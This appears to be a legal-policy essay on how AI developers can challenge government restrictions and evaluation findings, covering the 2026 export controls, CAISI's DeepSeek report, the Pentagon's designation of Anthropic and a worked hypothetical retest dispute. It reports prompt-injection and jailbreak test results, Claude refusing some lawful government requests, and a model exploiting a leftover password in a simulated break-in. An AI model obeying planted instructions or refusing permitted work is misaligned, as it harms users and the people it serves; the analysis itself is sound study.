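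Nearly all of this account comes from a company with a great deal to lose, and the government hasn't published its side. Officials had learned of a possible bypass within days of a launch to a huge number of users, and they couldn't immediately know its extent. A short pause might well have been defensible under Barchi. But an evaluator could have started a comparison with other models on the first day, which would have shown whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic made that comparison within the following two weeks.

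#### Duration and means of challenge

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee such a quick result, since the Secretary could take 30 days just to decide on a hearing request. But Anthropic got the controls lifted through talks, and when they ended it promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power. It may have offered these willingly, but a company that can't get a hearing is in a poor position to refuse.

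Anthropic could have applied for a licence. Export rules also let parties appeal many decisions to an Under Secretary at the Commerce Department, but the Secretary had signed this letter himself. The 2018 Act excludes the judicial review that applies to most federal agencies, which leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The controls ended a week later, so the court had no ban left to suspend.

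A restriction can take the less visible form of a request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that receives such a request has no order to appeal, even if refusing seems unwise.

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have stopped the June letter, which did not cite that ground. The bill should also cover orders issued without reasons, because officials could otherwise avoid section 8 by not giving any.

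| | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | FRONTIER Act, final order | EU Article 5(3) | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | The same | Urgent risk of serious damage, plus an infringement | Risk of military-intelligence use; emerging technology |
| Proof | Preliminary determination; adequate evidence at the hearing | Full finding | Prima facie finding of infringement | None disclosed in the letter |
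| Written reasons | Preliminary basis | Facts, main reasons and usually a technical assessment | Required by general EU law | Legal provisions only |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable | No fixed limit | Until further notice; 18 days in practice |
| Hearing | Decision within 30 days of a request | No new hearing on renewal | No deadline | None; licence application |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order | Yes, with no automatic stay | Yes, with no automatic suspension | Very limited |

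### Choices for the drafter

#### Should a challenge suspend the restriction?

An automatic stay would let any developer keep a dangerous model on sale by filing a form, but a rule against all stays would leave a developer under a plainly mistaken order for months. In Germany, a challenge normally suspends an official order, but the authority can make the order take effect at once if it explains in writing why the public interest requires this. A court can then restore the suspension. An AI statute could apply the German default to fines and reporting duties but reverse it for orders based on serious danger, which would take effect immediately unless the tribunal stayed them.

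#### A narrow restriction or a full ban?

The June letter allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no way to restrict access by citizenship, so the letter led to a worldwide shutdown. A regulator should therefore ask the developer which restrictions it can carry out, even if there is only time for a phone call. Useful options include disabling the model's hacking tools, limiting access to vetted customers, or allowing hosted access while forbidding publication of the weights. Section 8 expressly permits orders limited to particular users, uses or safeguards, but doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest effective order. War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, has called for a statutory review agency with proportionate remedies for similar reasons.

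#### When should it expire?

An expiry date requires the regulator to produce evidence if it wants to keep a restriction in place, instead of leaving the developer to seek its removal. The first period should be short because it rests on the weakest evidence, and every extension should require proof that the danger still exists. If weaker models already on sale have the same dangerous capability, the tribunal should ask what the restriction still achieves.

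#### How soon must the hearing take place?

Three weeks would give the developer's expert time to read the logs and the evaluator time to repeat a simple test. A complicated retest will take longer, so the developer should be able to ask for a later date. The regulator should be able to ask for one only if the developer has delayed access to the model.

#### Who pays for a mistaken order?

At present, the developer usually bears the loss from a restriction that later proves wrongful. A private company that wins a preliminary injunction in a US federal court normally has to provide security to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. In Hoffmann-La Roche, the House of Lords similarly let the British government obtain an interim injunction without promising to compensate the company.

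The French company Schneider Electric claimed about €1.7 billion in damages after the European Commission unlawfully blocked its merger with Legrand. In 2009 the Court of Justice limited its recovery to certain costs of taking part in the reopened merger review. So when EU judges refuse to suspend a measure because money can repair the harm, the developer may never receive that money.

Full compensation would be fairer to developers, but a regulator that risked a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. A statute could have the government pay the developer's legal and retesting costs whenever a tribunal finds the order unjustified, but cover the developer's wider losses only if officials withheld evidence or ignored a clear error. A developer that obtains a stay should likewise agree to pay for damage the model causes while the stay lasts, and provide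 insurance or security if it couldn't otherwise pay.

A clause combining most of these choices might read:

> The regulator may order restrictions on a model before a hearing if it has probable cause to believe that the model presents a serious danger and that waiting would risk irreversible harm. It may rely on a presumption under this Act for that purpose. The order must give reasons and be the narrowest one that would contain the danger and that the developer can carry out. It lapses after 21 days unless the tribunal has heard the developer and extended it, or the developer has asked for more time. Each extension may last at most 60 days and requires current evidence and, if the developer asks, a new hearing.

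## Which findings a court will review, and how closely

Once the tribunal has ruled on a restriction, the losing side can usually go to court. If an evaluator publishes a damaging report but no regulator acts on it, the dispute never reaches a tribunal, and courts often refuse to hear the developer's challenge.

### Reports that only inform

The US Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only "final agency action". Under Bennett v. Spear (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished its decision-making and the result determines someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences, which don't include lost sales.

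Two cases show how much harm a company can suffer without meeting this test. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a federal research institute published a guide for workers who remove asbestos. It recommended only respirators that supply clean air, although federal rules still allowed eleven other types. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the guide had in effect banned their products. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1988. According to ELR's summary of the case, *Industrial Safety Equip. Ass'n v. EPA*, the court held that the guide was nonbinding and purely informational.

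The tobacco industry had a stronger complaint about the EPA's 1993 classification of second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. A trial judge found in 1998 that the agency had settled on this conclusion before doing the research and then adjusted its statistical methods to reach it. The appeals court threw out his judgment in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002) without deciding whether he was right about the science. It accepted that the EPA had finished deciding but held that the report had no legal consequences, according to ELR's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*. Employers and local governments had relied on the report to ban smoking, but they had made those decisions themselves.

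The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supported the tobacco companies, argues in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* that an official statement that a product causes cancer can severely damage a business, so the business should be able to ask a court whether the statement is justified. The court answered that almost any government publication puts pressure on somebody, so allowing these lawsuits would lead to litigation over nearly all of them. An AI evaluator facing that much litigation might well stop publishing warnings.

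### Findings with legal consequences

The Supreme Court has been more willing to let people sue when an agency's view of the facts exposes them to penalties. Michael and Chantell Sackett had begun to fill in a lot in Idaho to build a house when the EPA told them that the land contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it. The government said they could owe up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed but could not sue until it took them to court. In Sackett v. EPA (2012), the Court unanimously held that they could sue right away.

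United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes (2016) is more useful for AI because it concerned a finding that didn't require anyone to do anything. Three companies wanted to mine peat in Minnesota. The Army Corps of Engineers determined that their land contained waters protected by federal law, partly because its wetlands were connected to a river about 120 miles away. A determination in the companies' favour would have bound the Corps and the EPA for five years. The Court reasoned that an adverse determination had legal consequences because it denied the companies this protection. The companies could challenge it in court without first mining and risking prosecution, or going through an expensive permit process.

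Under *Hawkes*, a statute that protects developers who receive a favourable finding probably also makes adverse findings reviewable, even if the drafters never mention courts. A presumption probably has the same effect, since it can decide who wins when the evidence is balanced. The government could reply that the presumption has no effect until a regulator starts a case, so the developer should wait. No court has settled this for AI findings, so a statute should specify when the developer may sue.

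Whether a court will review a finding also depends on who signs it. In Soundboard Association v. FTC (2018), the D.C. Circuit refused to review a letter from Federal Trade Commission staff saying that rules against automated calls covered a particular calling technology. The letter gave only the staff's view, so the agency had not finished deciding. An evaluator could avoid review by labelling every damaging report a staff paper. A finding should therefore carry a presumption only if an official who can speak for the whole body has signed it.

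### CAISI's report on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

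Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the report had found no hidden code and no secret transfer of data. He also complained that it conflated running DeepSeek's published weights on one's own computers with sending data to the company's service in China. CAISI had tested downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results provide little evidence about a product to which another company has added its own filters.

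Suppose an American company hosts a filtered DeepSeek model, and half its customers leave after reading CAISI's report on DeepSeek. The company probably can't challenge the report in court because, although CAISI had finished its evaluation, the report banned nothing and changed no one's legal rights. If the Commerce Department later relied on the report to bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek's models, the company could challenge that ban and dispute the tests as part of the case.

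In the respirator decision, the court also suggested that publicity might be reviewable as a sanction if an agency issued it to punish a company, especially if it was false or unauthorised. The hosting company could cite Lutnick's remark as evidence of that motive. But CAISI had an ordinary reason to test Chinese models, because the administration's AI Action Plan required it to, and a politician's enthusiasm for the result doesn't prove that anyone designed the tests to punish.

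A constitutional claim would face a similar obstacle. In Paul v. Davis (1976), Louisville police had sent shopkeepers a leaflet naming Edward Davis as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process, and that he would also have needed to lose some legal right or status.

#### Asking NIST to correct the report

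The hosting company can still ask for a correction under the Information Quality Act, which Congress attached to a spending law in December 2000. The act requires federal agencies to have a procedure for correcting information they publish. The White House's budget office wrote the general guidelines, and each agency has its own version.

Because CAISI is part of NIST, the company would write to NIST, identify the passage it disputes, explain why the passage falls short of the quality guidelines and propose a correction. The company has the burden of proof. NIST aims to send an answer or a progress report within 60 days. If NIST refuses the request, the company has 30 days to appeal to another official there. The budget office's 2019 guidance gives agencies 120 days to answer the first request, unless the parties agree to more.

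The guidelines require information that is likely to affect important public or private decisions to include enough detail about data and methods for a qualified person to reproduce the analysis. If secrecy prevents this, the agency should do especially rigorous checks and disclose them. Under these guidelines, the hosting company could reasonably ask NIST to publish the jailbreak's general type, the scoring rules and the number of attempts, and to state next to the 94 percent figure that it describes a model without added filters.

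If NIST refuses to correct a finding, a court is unlikely to order it to. In Salt Institute v. Leavitt (2006), salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce disputed a federal health institute's claim that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and asked for the trial data behind it. The appeals court held that they had no standing to sue because the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over NIST's refusal to correct its report on the collapse of 7 World Trade Center, also for lack of standing.

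That leaves the agency as the only judge of its own mistakes. Full court review of every informational report would be excessive, but a legislature could send the final appeal to a reviewer outside the agency who could see the logs and require a correction. It could also require the evaluator to publish the developer's reply with the report. Both measures are cheap, and neither would stop an evaluator from issuing a warning.

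#### Preparatory acts in the EU

EU courts apply a similar rule. In December 1980 the European Commission sent IBM a statement of objections, the document that sets out its case in a competition investigation. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul it. The Court refused in IBM v. Commission (60/81, 1981), because a company can challenge only an act that changes its legal position. When a decision takes several steps, a company normally has to wait for the last one before it sues, and can then raise any illegality in the earlier ones.

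An AI provider can't normally challenge an expert's evaluation report or the Commission's preliminary findings in court. It can challenge a decision that demands access to its model, restricts the model, classifies it as posing systemic risk or imposes a fine, if it sues within two months. If the Commission never takes such a decision, there is nothing for a court to annul, although the provider may claim damages if a report was seriously unlawful and caused it loss.

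### How closely US courts look

Once a case is properly in court, the amount of scrutiny depends on which part of the finding the developer disputes.

| Disputed point | US court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs the model completed | Looks for evidence that a reasonable person could accept | Checks that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent |
| What those runs imply about attacks on real companies | Asks whether the prediction is reasonable and properly explained | Asks whether the evidence is complete enough to support the prediction |
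| What the statute means by "without human help" | Decides for itself | Decides for itself |
| The size of a fine | Depends on the statute; a jury may have to decide liability | Can set the amount itself |

Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC (1983) is the best precedent for a regulator defending a prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent repository, so nobody could know whether this was true. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

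A claim, based on a model finishing a simulation, that it could break into real companies fits that description well. But the Court also noted that the nuclear commission openly discussed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose and overestimated other risks to compensate. An evaluator that reports only its conclusion can't claim the same deference. The deference also covers only the agency's special expertise, and a body that knows how to test models may know very little about hospital security.

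Less than three weeks later, in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Court showed that there were limits to its deference to agencies. A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

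Recent Supreme Court cases also support both deference and close review. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), which concerned an environmental study for a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's fact-dependent choices about how broad and detailed a study should be. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), it suspended a plan to reduce air pollution because the EPA had not properly answered a comment asking whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. An evaluator that ignores a developer's question about a leftover password similarly risks having a court suspend its finding.

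Biestek v. Berryhill (2019) should worry developers more. When Michael Biestek applied for disability benefits, a job expert testified that hundreds of thousands of jobs remained open to him, but she refused to hand over the confidential surveys that she said were part of the basis for her figures. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that such a refusal does not automatically prevent the testimony from counting as substantial evidence, which means only what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support a conclusion. If a statute doesn't require disclosure, a court could uphold an AI finding on the evaluator's word about logs that the developer never saw.

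Courts treat questions of law differently. Under the 1984 Chevron precedent, US judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly give an agency room to make choices.

The distinction will often matter. If a law restricts models that can attack a network "without human help", and the evaluator gave the model access to the network before the test began, a judge may have to decide whether giving access counts as help. CAISI's expertise in running the test would carry no special weight on that question.

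### How closely EU courts look

The Technical University of Munich bought a Japanese electron microscope and asked to import it duty-free. EU law allowed this only if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused after consulting a group of experts, who thought that a European microscope would do. In Technische Universität München (C-269/90, 1991), the Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid. The Court held that procedural guarantees are even more important when an authority has wide discretion on technical matters. The authority must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

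The Commission had failed on all three. It had never let the university state its case, and it had not explained its decision adequately. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography, the fields in which the university would use the microscope. A provider could make the same objection if the AI Office asked an expert in network attacks to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

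In Tetra Laval (C-12/03 P, 2005), a company that dominated the market for drinks cartons wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to win the market for bottling machines. A lower court annulled the decision, and the Commission complained that the judges had replaced its economic views with their own. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion over economics, but held that judges must still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. They should be particularly careful with a prediction, because the chain of cause and effect is harder to see.

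This test is probably more demanding than the one in *Baltimore Gas* on similar facts, although the wording may exaggerate the difference. Both courts would expect an evaluator to explain how it drew conclusions about a real network from a simulated one. An EU court is more likely to also ask whether the evaluator collected enough evidence to support those conclusions.

Fines get the closest scrutiny. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on providers of general-purpose models, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. This power covers only the amount of the fine. If the provider also disputes an order to withdraw its model, the court can annul that order but can't replace it with a milder one.

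### Counting the same expertise twice

A presumption of validity and deference are usually both justified on the ground that evaluators know more about testing models than tribunals and judges do. A statute that provides both may give the regulator credit twice for the same expertise.

Suppose the tribunal finds the evidence on a model's ability evenly balanced. The developer appeals, and the judges think there is a 65 percent chance the finding is wrong, but accept that a reasonable tribunal could have thought otherwise.

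| Rule at the hearing | Rule in court | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must persuade | Court decides afresh | Developer |
| Regulator must persuade | Court asks whether the decision was reasonable | Developer |
| Developer must persuade | Court decides afresh | Developer |
| Developer must persuade | Court asks whether the decision was reasonable | Regulator |

The regulator wins only when it has both advantages, and its restriction then stays in force even though the judges think it probably rests on a mistake. The regulator has not persuaded anyone independent, at any stage, that the finding is right.

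Deference to the tribunal isn't always double counting. If the tribunal heard the experts, read the logs and was itself persuaded, the judges are respecting its work and not the evaluator's reputation. The difficulty arises only when the presumption decided the point. A statute could separate the two situations:

> The tribunal must state whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the presumption. If so, the court must uphold the tribunal's findings of fact where substantial evidence supports them. If not, the court must decide for itself whether the developer has rebutted the presumption. The court must decide all questions of law for itself.

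This gives the hardest technical disputes to the judges who know least about them, so the court should be able to appoint its own expert or send a narrow question back to the tribunal. A tribunal might also claim too readily that it would have reached the same result anyway, so the clause works only if the tribunal has to give reasons for that claim.

### Who decides penalties

In the US, an agency may be able to ban a model by itself but still need a jury to fine the developer. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts used to hear, which include claims for money penalties but not requests for an order to stop doing something.

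The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading investors, tried him before its own judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that he was entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to impose fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury. A developer that lied to an evaluator therefore seems more likely to be entitled to a jury than one that released a model without a required test, though the Court read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly.

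The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that AT&T and Verizon had failed to protect customers' location data, and it issued orders against the two companies for more than $100 million in fines, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) recounts. Appeals courts disagreed about whether this violated the right to a jury. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that it did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

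The vote was 8–1. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) explains that the justices treated the orders as mere statements of the FCC's views. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government sues it and a jury hears the whole case from the start. Justice Thomas dissented because the FCC had told the companies in its orders to pay. In his view, the decision punished them for obeying an order they believed in good faith to be binding. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether the orders had misled the companies and entitled them to a refund.

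A legislature can copy this arrangement for AI, but the penalty notice should state plainly that the developer need not pay before a trial. Otherwise a cautious company may pay at once and lose its chance at a jury trial. The FCC's statute also generally forbids the commission from using an unpaid, unproven penalty against a company in other commission proceedings. An AI statute needs a similar rule, or the regulator could use the notice to refuse the developer a licence without proving the charge.

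The presumption can probably apply in a jury trial without violating the right to a jury. In Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad (1915), a federal commission had found a railway's coal rates unreasonable, and the law made its findings prima facie evidence when a coal shipper sued for compensation. The railway argued that this interfered with its right to a jury. The Supreme Court disagreed because the railway could still contest every issue and the jury still decided the facts. A conclusive presumption would fail that test because the developer could not contest the finding before the jury.

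### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The first big American court battle over an official judgment that an AI developer is dangerous arose from a dispute over terms of use, not from a published evaluation. The US military had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

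According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that if it did not give way within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use a different law to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply the model. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

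#### Two courts and one record

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and granted a permanent injunction. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was already using. The government later backed away from that claim, and it also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason was a lack of trust, based on the company's criticism in the press. The judge held that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the first statute and punished Anthropic for its speech, and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand.

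The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, that court ruled two to one against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

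The courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that training a model to refuse tasks could count as manipulation even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors will now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

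But the two courts also read the evidence of Claude's refusals differently. Judge Lin noted that the agency involved in one refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem, and that nothing showed the agency was dissatisfied. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals as support for the designation even though Anthropic had later resolved them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Such an incident can be enough for a judge who asks whether an official's worry was reasonable, but a judge who suspects that the worry was a pretext will want to know why nobody raised it at the time.

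They also differed on procedure. The department had skipped the notice that the second statute normally requires before an exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority treated this as harmless error and rejected the due process claim because Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards.

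The law firm Steptoe reads the decision as going further. In *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the firm says the court required only that the determination be reasonable, and held that ambiguities in the statute should be read in the government's favour because national security was at stake. If that is right, a regulator that invokes national security may regain some of the deference on legal questions that it lost in *Loper Bright*.

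The decision may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The full court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction and the Washington ruling both stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts but can't enforce the broader ban.

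#### What an evaluation could have tested

The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when ordered. That fear is partly about how the model behaves, which an evaluator could have tested by giving the military version of Claude several hundred lawful tasks, counting the refusals and running the same tasks on competing models. Anthropic could then have disputed the choice of tasks or the scoring. The department could still have argued that the company might insist on its contract in the middle of a war or train a later version differently, because testing could not have settled either question.

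Under current law, an official who commissions a test of a model gives the developer logs and error rates to challenge, while one who relies on a short memorandum about trust gives it much less to contest. A statute that sets strict conditions for evaluation findings will widen this gap if it sets none for such memoranda. The statute should require a regulator that restricts a model because of what the model can or will do to base the restriction on an evaluation, or explain in writing why testing was impossible or too slow. If the regulator provides neither an evaluation nor a good explanation, the court should decide the disputed facts for itself.

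## A worked dispute under one possible statute

The hypothetical clause below combines the earlier choices about proof, disclosure, retesting and interim restrictions. It assumes that one public evaluator tests models and can restrict them, and that an independent tribunal hears disputes. The statute applies to any model that completes a prescribed simulated break-in at a company in at least 50 percent of valid runs.

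### The clause

| Illustrative text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The tribunal must presume that a recorded test result is correct if the evaluator proves that it published its method and fixed the decision line beforehand, recorded the model version and harness, measured or estimated the test's error rate, used testers with no stake in the outcome, and kept complete logs. | An evaluator with good records should not have to prove every run from scratch when nobody can point to a mistake. |
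| 2. No presumption applies to a judgment that a model is too dangerous. | How much danger the public should accept is a policy question, which a test result cannot answer. |
| 3. The presumption ends if the developer produces credible evidence of a fault that could have changed the result. A fault could have done so if leaving out the runs in which it may have helped or hindered the model would move the result across the statutory line, or would leave no runs. | Most tests have small faults, and only those that might alter the outcome should matter. |
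| 4. The evaluator must then prove that the result would more likely than not have been on the same side of the line without the fault. | The evaluator made the mistake and can most easily find out what difference it made. |
| 5. The presumption also ends on any point on which the evaluator has withheld relevant evidence from the developer's outside expert. | A developer cannot find a fault in records that nobody on its side may read. |
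| 6. The developer may ask for one retest within 14 days after its expert receives the logs. The parties must fix the number of runs beforehand, and the tribunal must count the valid runs from both tests together. | One retest can correct a mistake, but repeated retests would let a developer keep trying until it got lucky. |
| 7. The evaluator may restrict a model at once if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model presents a serious danger. The restriction lapses after 21 days unless the tribunal hears the developer and confirms it until a stated date. | A fixed date stops the evaluator from winning by delay. |

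The developer has a lighter burden under this clause than under the redrafted CAISI clause, which required it to show that the finding was probably wrong. Now it only has to produce evidence of a fault that matters. The lighter burden suits an evaluator without much of a track record.

The FRONTIER Act contains no presumption about test results. At a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must show "adequate evidence". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this "the burden of justifying the order", which sounds more demanding than the bill's wording. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, a requirement worth copying.

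Other proposals are less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators would let the government block some releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" and due process, and one sponsor says the group is still seeking advice on the wording. Either group could still add a clause like this one.

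### The dispute

On 6 March 2028, the evaluator reports that Tern, a model from an invented company called Northmere, completed the exercise in 12 of 20 runs, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 39 to 78 percent. The evaluator orders Northmere to switch off Tern's network-attack tools. The order will lapse on 27 March and provides for the tools to be restored if a sound test puts Tern below the threshold.

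The interval extends well below 50 percent, so Tern may have reached the threshold by luck. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent has about a 24 percent chance of completing at least 10 of 20 runs. The statute uses recorded runs despite this risk because a court can check them, while nobody can observe the true rate directly. A drafter who finds this risk too high could require 40 runs, which would reduce it to about 13 percent.

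Northmere's outside expert receives the logs on 8 March. On 15 March she finds an administrator's password in a text file on the simulated network. The evaluator's engineers had used the password while building the network and forgotten to delete it. In five of the 12 successful runs, Tern opened the file and logged in with the password. Northmere submits this evidence the same day and asks for a retest.

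Without those five runs, the result is 7 of 15, or 47 percent. This is below the 50 percent threshold, so the presumption ends. If only four successes had been affected, the result would have been 8 of 16, which still meets the threshold.

If the clause had instead counted the affected runs as failures, three would have been enough, because the result would have fallen to 9 of 20. Leaving the runs out is fairer to the evaluator, since Tern might have succeeded in some of them without the password. A legislature has to choose one method in advance, because in a close case the choice can decide whether the presumption survives.

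The evaluator now has to prove that Tern would have crossed the line anyway. It needs at least three of the five affected runs to have succeeded without the password, which would bring the total back to 10 of 20. If Tern's chance of success in each run is 7/15, the probability of three or more successes in five is:

10 × (7/15)³ × (8/15)² + 5 × (7/15)⁴ × (8/15) + (7/15)⁵ ≈ 0.44

The evaluator's case is therefore slightly less likely than not to be right. If neither side had any other evidence, Northmere would win.

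The tribunal hears both sides on 20 March. Two days later it confirms the restriction until 19 April, which gives an outside verifier time to retest the model. An interim restriction requires only reasonable grounds, so the tribunal can confirm it even though the evaluator would lose on the present evidence. A 44 percent chance that the model exceeds the threshold is a reasonable ground for switching off one set of tools for four more weeks, but a much weaker ground for taking the whole model off the market.

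The parties agree on 40 runs. The verifier uses the sealed version of Tern and the original network, with only the password file deleted. Northmere's expert watches the runs, which finish on 11 April.

#### If Tern completes 12 of 40

The retest result is 30 percent, with an interval of about 18 to 45 percent. Adding the 15 unaffected runs from the original test gives 19 of 55, or 35 percent. The evaluator withdraws the finding on 13 April and Northmere switches the tools back on, 38 days after the order.

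Under a statute that restricted any model able to complete the attack at all, the password would have made no difference to the outcome.

#### If Tern completes 28 of 40

The retest result is 70 percent, with an interval of about 55 to 82 percent. The combined result is 35 of 55, or 64 percent. The finding stands because Tern crosses the threshold without the password.

The evaluator must still persuade the tribunal that the restriction is justified, without the help of any presumption. Northmere argues that security companies need the tools to test their clients' defences. On 18 April the tribunal confirms the restriction for ordinary customers until 16 June but lets vetted security companies use the tools. The evaluator will need current evidence to extend the restriction beyond 16 June.

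### Changing one term at a time

| Change to the clause | Retest would give 12 of 40 | Retest would give 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tools return on 13 April | Restriction continues, except for vetted companies |
| Developer needs clear and convincing proof | Tools return on 13 April, but Northmere would lose without the retest | No change |
| Developer gets no access to logs | Restriction continues, because nobody knows to remove the password | No change |
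| An appeal automatically suspends the restriction | No change | Tools return to everyone during the appeal |
| Presumption also covers the judgment of risk | A restriction might survive even though the test result does not | A full ban becomes much easier to defend |

#### Clear and convincing proof

Northmere would have to show clearly that a test without the password would have put Tern below the threshold. Based on the original logs, Northmere has only about a 56 percent chance of being right, so it would lose unless it waited for the retest. A retest result of 12 in 40 would probably be enough, because the whole interval is below 50 percent.

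The higher standard matters most when the retest is close. Suppose Tern completes 18 of 40 runs, or 45 percent, with an interval of about 31 to 60 percent. Northmere would win under the original clause but would probably lose under the higher standard, because Tern could easily score above the threshold on another test.

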